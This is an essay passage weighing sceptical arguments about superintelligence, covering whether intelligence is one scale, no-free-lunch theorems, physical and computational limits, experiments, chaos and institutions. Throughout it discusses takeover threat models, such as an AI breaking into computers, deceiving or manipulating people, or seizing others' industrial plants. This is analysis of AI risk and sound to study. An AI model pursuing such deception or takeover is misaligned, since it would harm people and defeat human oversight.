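Chilson and Schwitzgebel still think the scalar view misleads people. They imagine someone who divides thinking into types of task, weights them, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 on "Model X". They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They also expect the problem to last, because AI works so differently from a brain that people will probably keep some strengths of their own. They think a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything.

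The charge has some arithmetic support. If scores on different abilities were unrelated, a randomly chosen mind would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all of ten abilities. But developers look for whatever their system does badly and train it on that, so its abilities are not chosen at random. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and researchers have started to check whether the same is true of AI systems.

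### Ranks and amounts

Another version of the charge is that intelligence wouldn't be a quantity even if it could be ranked. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, takes this from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that amounts of a quantity must be made up of smaller amounts. Two one-metre sticks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre stick, but IQ points don't add up this way. An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so a person with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

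Brock criticises people who forecast AI by extending a trend line. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked successive models as a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a smart high schooler. Brock is right that both need a scale with equal steps, and that nobody has established one. A weighted average has the same weakness. If the arithmetic test were marked so that B and C got 100 instead of 10, while A still got 3, the weights that favour persuasion and planning would put B ahead of A again.

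But dominance depends only on who comes first on each scale, so C would still dominate A and B if someone stretched any of the scales. Similarly, a jeweller who sees diamond scratch topaz knows that diamond is harder without knowing how much harder.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only improvement at designing AI, which is one ability or a small group of them. An explosion may seem to require that intelligence be a measurable quantity because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially without a scale. The single-quantity view enters at the next step, when someone assumes that a machine with superhuman skill at designing AI will also be superhuman at diplomacy.

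Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the effects of AI, goes further than Brock. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he calls intelligence a subjective judgment, "more like 'beauty' or 'virtue'", and says that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". He relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have separate musical, spatial, linguistic and other intelligences. He also points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law.

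Kaplan's example is good, but it weakens his comparison of intelligence with beauty. Whether a machine can practise law is not a matter of taste, and clients would find out fairly quickly. Kaplan accepts that AI could help someone design a deadly and highly contagious virus. He reaches this conclusion without first deciding how intelligent the AI is, and people worried about other abilities can assess them in the same way.

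### From one performance to general competence

People who have never seen Bostrom's graph can pick up the scalar view from ordinary words. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, borrows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "think" and "intelligence" that have many meanings packed into them. "Learn" is another, because, as Brooks (2017) points out, learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and learning to write code is very different from learning your way around a city. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they imagine it learning as they would and expect it to pick up the next thing just as easily.

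He also warns against inferring competence from performance. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you sensible directions, you can reasonably ask them how to pay on the bus. If someone tells you that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people can't eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption, but they couldn't answer any questions and had no concept of a person. People who heard about the captions assumed the programs had this related knowledge, because a human who could write the captions would have it.

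Brooks was right about those programs, but today's chatbots can both caption the photo and answer the questions, so his examples don't show that machines must be narrow. They do show that the links between abilities in people are a bad guide to the links in machines, which means each ability needs its own test.

The charge counts against sceptics as much as against enthusiasts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that are usually right but can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Some critics treat such a mistake as proof that the program understands nothing. That would be reasonable if intelligence were a single quantity, because a mind that failed at something so easy would have to be low on the scale. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure is no evidence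 that an AI lacks broad ability, just as a high IQ test score is no evidence that an AI has it.

Brooks also says that chess programs are nowhere near human competence at chess, even though they beat every human, because they can't explain their moves and don't know that they are playing a game. Those limits matter a lot to someone who wants a chess teacher, but Kasparov still lost to one of these programs in 1997. Similarly, if an AI broke into a bank's computers and emptied the accounts, the bank would lose the same amount whether or not the AI knew what a bank was.

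### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the term is supposed to describe human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" at it because playing well means searching through a huge number of possible continuations, and people don't have enough memory to do that.

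Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer that can run any program, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess. He pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game and went on to invent science and the 747.

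LeCun and colleagues replied at length in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They object that nobody has unlimited time and memory. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the best human player ever, is bad at chess by any objective standard, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. They argue that people don't notice how narrow they are because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

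The objection about time is strong. Suppose a chess program checks ten million positions a second, and a person following its instructions with a pencil checks one a minute. The person would need about 19 years to do one second of the program's work. In theory the person can do anything the program can, but far too slowly to compete in a tournament.

But if humans are narrow, it should be easier to outdo them. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also learn useful tasks that no human can do. They say that this isn't general intelligence, and that the system wouldn't have to master all human tasks at once. This distinction won't much reassure people who worry about superintelligence, because software is easy to copy. One copy could learn chess, another law and another biochemistry, and together they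 might dominate us even if no single copy did.

LeCun seems to accept something close to this. A reader in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, noticed that he denies artificial general intelligence exists while expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". LeCun has other reasons for not being afraid, mainly that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. But on scale, he and Hassabis disagree mostly about what to call such a machine.

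### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides of that argument accept the no-free-lunch theorem, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on it when they call true generality infeasible. The theorem concerns learning from examples. Suppose a program is given the answers for eight of ten mushrooms and has to predict whether each of the other two is poisonous or safe. There are four possible combinations. If all four are equally likely whatever the first eight were like, any learner will get one of the two right on average, which is no better than guessing at random.

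The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets exactly 50% on examples it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. People often conclude that every kind of problem needs its own specialised learner, which is roughly Kelly's rule about optimising every dimension.

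Wolpert's theorem depends on giving "all possible problems" the same weight. In that collection, a mushroom that looks just like seven poisonous ones is as likely to be safe as any other. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the tosses themselves. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. So the theorem averages almost entirely over noise, which nobody can learn to predict.

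By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that they could compress the labels in many real datasets a great deal, and that different kinds of data share some of the same structure. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them into the shape of images, and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the tables had no spatial structure. They also point out that one design, the transformer, now does many jobs that used to need separate specialised programs.

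Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion by weighting problems unequally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a free lunch exists if simpler problems are treated as more likely than complicated ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects the assumption of no structure as absurd in any real situation, and adds that if it were true, general learning would be futile, contrary to people's experience.

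A stronger theorem holds for any choice of weights. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states that "every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed". For a program that predicts the next digit in a stream of zeros and ones, one such task is a stream in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program will always be wrong, while a second program that runs a copy of the first and reverses its answers will always be right. So no learner can be best at everything, and Kelly and LeCun are correct on this point.

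But the theorem applies to human learners too, and it doesn't predict who will do better at medicine or war. The tasks a learner fails at may be ones that someone designed to make it fail. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each one. This is true, but the number of tasks that matter to people is finite, and many have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, but a general system could still use a specialist program to fold proteins, as a biologist does.

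### The abilities that confer power

Russell first replies to Kelly that a machine could exceed us on every relevant dimension of intelligence, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standards. He calls this a "rather strong assumption" and thinks he can do without it. In his second reply, he says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. If Kelly is right, it is therefore meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it.

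This is the best reply to Kelly, because it shows that one mind can have another at its mercy without being better at everything. Some abilities matter much more than others for power. A chimpanzee with ten times the memory for digits would be no safer from people with chainsaws. A machine could therefore threaten us without being able to do everything we can, and the fact that people still do some things better, as Kelly points out about Google, doesn't guarantee our safety.

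The reply doesn't show that a machine would have the abilities that matter. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to a similar comparison by Bostrom, who said on American public radio in 2015 that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. Brock asks, "Which properties of the animal are we attributing to the software?" He wants an account of what the machine could accomplish and how this would give it power over people who resist. Humans have power over chimpanzees because of tools, language and large organisations that took many generations to build. A lone, unarmed person in a forest has very little power over them, and it isn't obvious how much of human power is due to any one person's intelligence.

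Kelly and the others are right that nobody can put all minds in a single order. They are also right to reject an argument that runs from "this system is superhuman at mathematics" to "it is very intelligent" to "it will be superhuman at persuasion". That argument fails unless the two abilities go together in machines. But the claim that a particular machine could break into computers, deceive people and carry out a plan over several years, all better than any human, doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. The claim may be false, but the lack of such a scale doesn't show that it is.

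Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments people should be having. One of these is about which combination of abilities a takeover would need. If it needs five and a machine has only four, the machine may fail, however far ahead it is on those four. It could perhaps hire people to supply the fifth, but it would then depend on them.

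The Princeton CITP post predicts that machines will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, so there may never be a day when AI becomes smarter than people. A system could become better than any expert at designing viruses while still being worse than most people at running an office. It would still be below average on many scales of general intelligence, but it would endanger anyone within reach of someone willing to make the viruses.

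## The charge that thinking cannot escape physical and practical limits

A design for a virus does no harm until someone makes the virus, which takes a laboratory and usually several failed attempts. Sceptics who make this argument think that most ambitious goals also require physical work and trial and error, and that a machine would run into obstacles however well it could think. They disagree with those who warn of AI risk mainly about how much a machine could achieve before it met these obstacles, and about whether the obstacles would hold back a machine as much as they hold back people.

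### Ceilings on intelligence

The fourth heresy in Kelly's 2017 essay on The Technium is that every dimension of intelligence is finite. He reasons that temperature, space and speed all have limits as far as science knows, so reason probably has one too. This seems right, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. An AI could be far below the limit and still be dangerous, just as an oven can burn someone at far below the highest possible temperature.

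The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that some limits may come from complexity and not directly from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit on stable relationships that is estimated from the link between brain size and social group size in primates and falls between 100 and 250 for humans. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh grants that nothing shows humans are close to it, but he sees little reason to think it is far above us either. Dunbar's number, however, gives little reason to expect that such a limit would hold AI back much. It applies to a brain of a particular size, and people have worked around it by setting up companies with 100,000 employees, most of whom never meet each other.

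In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device that runs on 20 watts, like the brain, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each passes on one signal a second, Landauer's bound allows about 70 million erasures for every signal. This estimate is crude, and erasing more bits doesn't make a machine more intelligent. But nothing in it suggests that the brain is close to the physical limit for 20 watts, and a data centre can use more power than that.

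Engineers run into other limits long before they reach Landauer's bound. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) complains that people who write about superintelligence forget that "computation is physical". He has spent years making models run on cheaper hardware and is not opposed to AI (he later said that it produced more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation). A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic, and the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors therefore help arithmetic much more than they help memory, which already takes up almost all of a chip's area.

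By his account, graphics chips stopped giving much more performance for their price around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on one-off gains, such as storing each number in 8 bits and then in 4, and they can't keep halving the number of bits. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling, or building larger models with more computing power, could continue for only one or two more years.

This is a serious argument about how cheaply companies can build better AI, but it doesn't show how good AI can get. Dettmers thinks better software could make the expensive hardware a liability. AI also kept improving. Less than eleven months after he wrote, AI models refuted a central conjecture about which problems are hard to compute.

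He also claims that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut couldn't supply enough energy for larger ones. If so, the limit comes from digestion and doesn't apply to a computer connected to a power station.

In his third heresy, Kelly objects, like LeCun and his colleagues, that no real computer has unlimited time and memory. He concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed, and that growing it would hardly be worthwhile because people can already make a human in nine months. This counts against copying human minds into silicon, but not against building machines that think differently and better. Kelly himself expects AI's strangeness to be its main asset.

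### Diminishing returns

Even if the ceiling is far away, each step towards it could be harder than the last. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works this out from a formula in Bostrom's book. Intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by the resistance to improvement, R:

dI/dt = O / R

Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, its effort always equals its intelligence, and the resistance stays at 10. Its intelligence grows by a little over 10% a month and reaches about 1,100 after 70 months. Now suppose the resistance is always 10 times the machine's intelligence, because the machine makes the easy improvements first. Its intelligence grows by 0.1 every month and reaches only 8 after 70 months.

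Benthall argues that resistance to improvement becomes very high for prediction, which is part of almost every other skill. A machine that already calculates perfectly can't become more accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. It can change its starting assumptions intelligently only by learning from data, and it has to observe the world to get more data. He concludes that a machine couldn't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself.

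The limits he lists may be a long way off, though, since no existing system comes close to perfect calculation on any sizable problem. Linear growth can also be fast, as it would be for a machine that gained one human lifetime of learning every day.

Other sceptics argue from history. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, pointed out in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but in Chollet's judgement physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites a finding by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early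 1970s. Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and was told that AI improves one level at a time, with each level taking an exponential improvement in computation.

These examples are good evidence that research gets harder, but weaker evidence that AI research will slow down, because its pace also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. An 18-fold increase over about 40 years is only about 7% a year. A company can add copies of an AI researcher much faster than universities can train engineers, if it has the chips to run them. Mukunda mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought that assumes returns fall. It still gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would squeeze three years of progress into one.

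Walsh doubts that being good at a task makes a system good at improving how it learns. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had made every improvement to its algorithms. His distinction is less reassuring now that, as Mukunda reports, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merge. Researchers need code to test ideas for better algorithms, although writing it isn't the same as having those ideas.

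Brooks warns against extending any exponential curve without asking what drives it. Between 2003 and 2007, the memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate an iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best one on sale that year had 128. Once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music collection, customers had no reason to pay for more memory. He thinks that AI never followed an exponential law, and that deep learning was an isolated breakthrough that nobody predicted.

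Customers seem less likely to stop wanting better AI, at least while there are jobs it can't do. But the warning applies to anyone who predicts the date of a superintelligence by extrapolating from four models.

### Experiments

Kelly's fifth heresy is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He calls the mistake of believing otherwise "thinkism." He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, many of which give contradictory results and lead to more experiments, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He thinks physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

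Pinker makes a similar point with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. He thinks people who fear superintelligence confuse it with the demon. A real machine would have to learn about the world one subject at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and it couldn't do this faster than events happen. Reading the whole internet wouldn't make it omniscient, because even a huge collection of data is finite.

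A machine could run its experiments in simulation. Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that someone then has to check it against the real thing to see whether the omission mattered. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He accepts that AI will speed up science a lot, partly because simulations can pick out the most promising experiments, but he doesn't expect instant discoveries.

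The time a project spends on experiments limits how much it gains from faster thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the project's time and experiments take up the rest. If thinking became instant and nothing else changed, the project would take 1 − f of its old time, so it would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast if thinking took half the time, and ten times as fast if it took nine tenths. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

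Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Mukunda is sceptical of this tenfold speed-up. If all AI did was make thinking instant, research would go ten times faster only if biologists now spend nine tenths of their time thinking, and people who have worked in a biology lab will doubt that they do.

But the formula assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. A better thinker may need fewer, because it wastes less time on ideas that were never going to work. If it needs only a fifth as many, the maximum speed-up is five times as large:

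| Share of time spent thinking | Maximum speed-up, same experiments | Maximum speed-up, a fifth of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 |

One of Mukunda's examples supports this reply, although he uses it to show the value of feedback. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was much quicker than testing each one on a full-size aeroplane. They still needed experiments, but they chose cheap and informative ones, and they beat a rival who had far more resources.

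In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models how much time an agent can save by choosing well which hypotheses to test. Most of the hypotheses are useless, and each test takes the same time whoever runs it. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it spots the best hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a person spots it one time in ten and a perfect machine always does, the machine makes progress at most 10 times as fast, however hard the problem is. In simulations, even the perfect machine took nearly 100 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

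However, the cap of 10 depends on the assumption about how often people spot the best hypothesis. If they did so only one time in a thousand, the same model would allow a speed-up of almost 1,000 when hardly any hypotheses in the pool were worth testing. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for cancer research. Experiments can also run in parallel, so a company with enough money can test 10,000 drug candidates in the time it takes to test one, though it can't speed up the final trial, which has to follow patients as they age.

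How well these limits protect people depends on what the machine is trying to do. Mukunda observes that AI has done best where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and that curing cancer is different because living systems can take years to respond. Breaking into a computer is more like coding, because a machine could try thousands of approaches in an afternoon and get immediate feedback on whether each one worked.

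After the experiments, a design still has to be built. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for just 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, according to a calculation that Mukunda cites. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. He concludes that an advantage in thinking isn't an army or a power grid, and can't build one overnight. But without the work at Los Alamos, the United States would have had uranium and plutonium but no bomb. And a machine wouldn't have to build its own plants if it could gain control of other people's.

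### Chaos

Some things stay unpredictable no matter how many experiments anyone runs. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) therefore reply to Laplace that even if the exact present determines the exact future, an approximate measurement of the present doesn't give an approximate forecast of the distant future. Their main example is the weather, where forecasts more than about 10 days ahead are worse than guesses based on the historical climate of the place.

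Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown to 32 times its original size. Since 32 is five doublings, the forecast lasts 10 days. If better instruments halve the original error, it takes one more doubling to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Instruments 1,000 times as precise add about 20 days, and instruments a million times as precise add about 40. In general, the forecast lasts

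T = d × log₂(E/e)

where d is the doubling time, e is the original error, and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Because of the logarithm, each extra two days means halving the original error again. Quantum physics prevents anyone from reducing the error to zero, so even unlimited intelligence couldn't extend the forecast forever.

People may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them sometimes behave chaotically, and think this probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow. Chaos is a good reason to reject such stories.

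Unpredictability is a much weaker reason to feel safe from manipulation, because con artists succeed without predicting their victims' every word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that a good AI planner would produce plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things, and objected that a machine can be far better than humans without being omniscient. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a game in which chaos limits everyone's skill. Nobody can plan the ball's path through many bounces, so players who want to improve often try to avoid the chaos.

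Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't. For example, we can expect Moscow to be cold in January without knowing the weather on each day. Feedback also makes it possible to control a system without predicting its every movement. Mukunda says the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics, knew that an unstable machine stays upright if the rider keeps correcting it.

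### Hard computational problems

Other problems are too hard for computers even when all the information is available. Walsh argues that even exponentially improving machines are "no match for computational complexity". The standard example is 3-SAT. You have n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names a position for each of three switches, and it is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

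A set of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of checking them all. For 100 switches, a computer that checked a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more switches in the same time.

People had found cleverer methods, but their worst-case time still grew exponentially. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that this growth is unavoidable. More precisely, it was that for some fixed number c greater than 1, no method could always finish in fewer than about cⁿ steps.

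On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis with a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly than any exponential. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's method, which can also count the solutions, and there is a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the hardness of other problems had relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support.

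The discovery doesn't help anyone solve real problems yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's method only checks every possibility until a problem has about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

P versus NP also remains open. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP. That question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A method's time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still grow much faster than any fixed power of n.

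The refutation weakens the sceptics' case a little, because it shows that a limit many experts believed in wasn't real. Other limits are theorems, so they can't be refuted in this way. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, and Walsh is right that faster computers won't change that.

But problems that are hard for machines are hard for humans too. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Chess programs don't play perfectly even on the ordinary board, yet they beat every human. Walsh concedes that AI often gets by with heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work, though he expects these to fail on some problems.

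Computational hardness would protect people only if they relied on a problem that the machine had to solve exactly, such as breaking encryption. But the security of everyday encryption rests on unproved conjectures, and a thief who can't crack a password may be able to trick someone into giving it away.

### Other people and institutions

In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives anyone much control over others. Besides Stephen Hawking's cat, he cites Australia's emus. In the 1930s, soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. He concludes that even groups of humans with modern technology can lose to less intelligent creatures.

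However, the army sent only three men with two guns against the emus. The government later had more success by paying hunters, who claimed tens of thousands of bounties in 1934. Emus survive in Australia because nobody powerful has tried very hard to get rid of them. Russell thinks chimpanzees are in much the same position.

Cegłowski's better argument is that intelligence belongs to civilisations as well as to individuals. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. Pinker similarly says that without human cooperation, an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and the infrastructure that supplies it.

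An AI would start in a civilisation that sells almost anything to almost anyone who pays, not on a desert island. It would have many ways to get help, but also a reason to keep people alive until machines could run the mines and power stations without them. The argument from physical and practical limits is therefore much stronger against a sudden takeover than against a slow one.

Cegłowski also expects an AI to need a long childhood, because more intelligent animals take longer to develop and an AI would have to learn about people by dealing with them at human speed. But unlike a child, one AI system can talk to millions of people at once, and its developers can then put whatever it learns into as many copies as they like.

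Organisations can be slow to change even when better technology is available. Brooks, who co-founded the robot company iRobot, gave several examples in 2017. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers dating from the early 1960s and planned to keep them until at least 2040. Its nuclear missiles relied on eight-inch floppy disks. A driverless van drove 20 kilometres on a German motorway at 90 kilometres an hour in 1987, but thirty years later nobody had deployed self-driving cars on a large scale. Brooks explains that new software costs almost nothing to distribute, while new hardware is expensive, so owners keep old hardware for as long as it works. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI takes over the world's resources to make paper clips. Brooks calls this a "nutty fantasy" because he expects people to be worrying about physical wiring for decades.

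Some of this old equipment does protect people. A cable that connects only two machines gives a distant hacker no way in. But Brooks is mostly describing owners who have no reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in only about three years, even though most of its money went on industrial plants. An AI that had broken into a system also wouldn't have to wait for the owner to upgrade it.

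In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Unlike the argument about thinkism, this one could hold even if machines needed hardly any experiments. It is strongest for uses of AI that people must choose to adopt, and weaker for an AI that acts without asking them. They don't rely on slow adoption alone for safety, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

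## What writers on AI risk say about the limits of intelligence

The magic objection accuses people who worry about AI of giving intelligence unlimited power or of leaving its power unexplained, which are different faults. Pointing out the limits of intelligence counts against them only if they overlook those limits, and most of the prominent writers say somewhere that intelligence has limits. Fewer explain how a machine would get close to those limits or how long it would take.

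### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky is most open to this objection in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 piece that is part story and part essay. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", which revises its beliefs perfectly according to the laws of probability, watching the world through a webcam. He writes that it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

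In the story, the stars begin to flicker in code. Humans, who in this world have an average IQ of 140, receive a picture of about four million bits and then another every ten years. They work out the physics of the senders' universe, realise they are living in a simulation, and eventually take over the world of the aliens running the simulation, who are not very intelligent. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of his data.

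He also thinks intelligence has a limit, which is that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. He complains that people assume anything bounded has a bound of a familiar size. A supernova's power is bounded too, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone standing near one. He writes that nobody will ever come close to using their data efficiently, but partly retracts this because he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence. He would bet on the claim, though not at extreme odds.

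A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the apple claim in April 2023. One frame rules out every possible world that doesn't fit it, which is a lot, but infinitely many worlds remain. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, since its markings shift most near the middle, disappear at one edge and appear at the other. A third frame makes it possible to calculate an acceleration. If the apple has fallen distances x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames taken a time t apart, its acceleration is

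a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

But any three distances fit some constant acceleration, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Each frame after that adds less information. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could reveal that the first 2,000 didn't.

None of this explains why the apple accelerates. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with the same force, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. A second apple would make his theory look worse, because the two would fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times harder. When Henry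 Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms and an apparatus shielded from draughts.

General relativity is harder still to detect. Near the Earth's surface it differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, so over the first five centimetres of the fall the two theories disagree by less than the width of an atom. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory.

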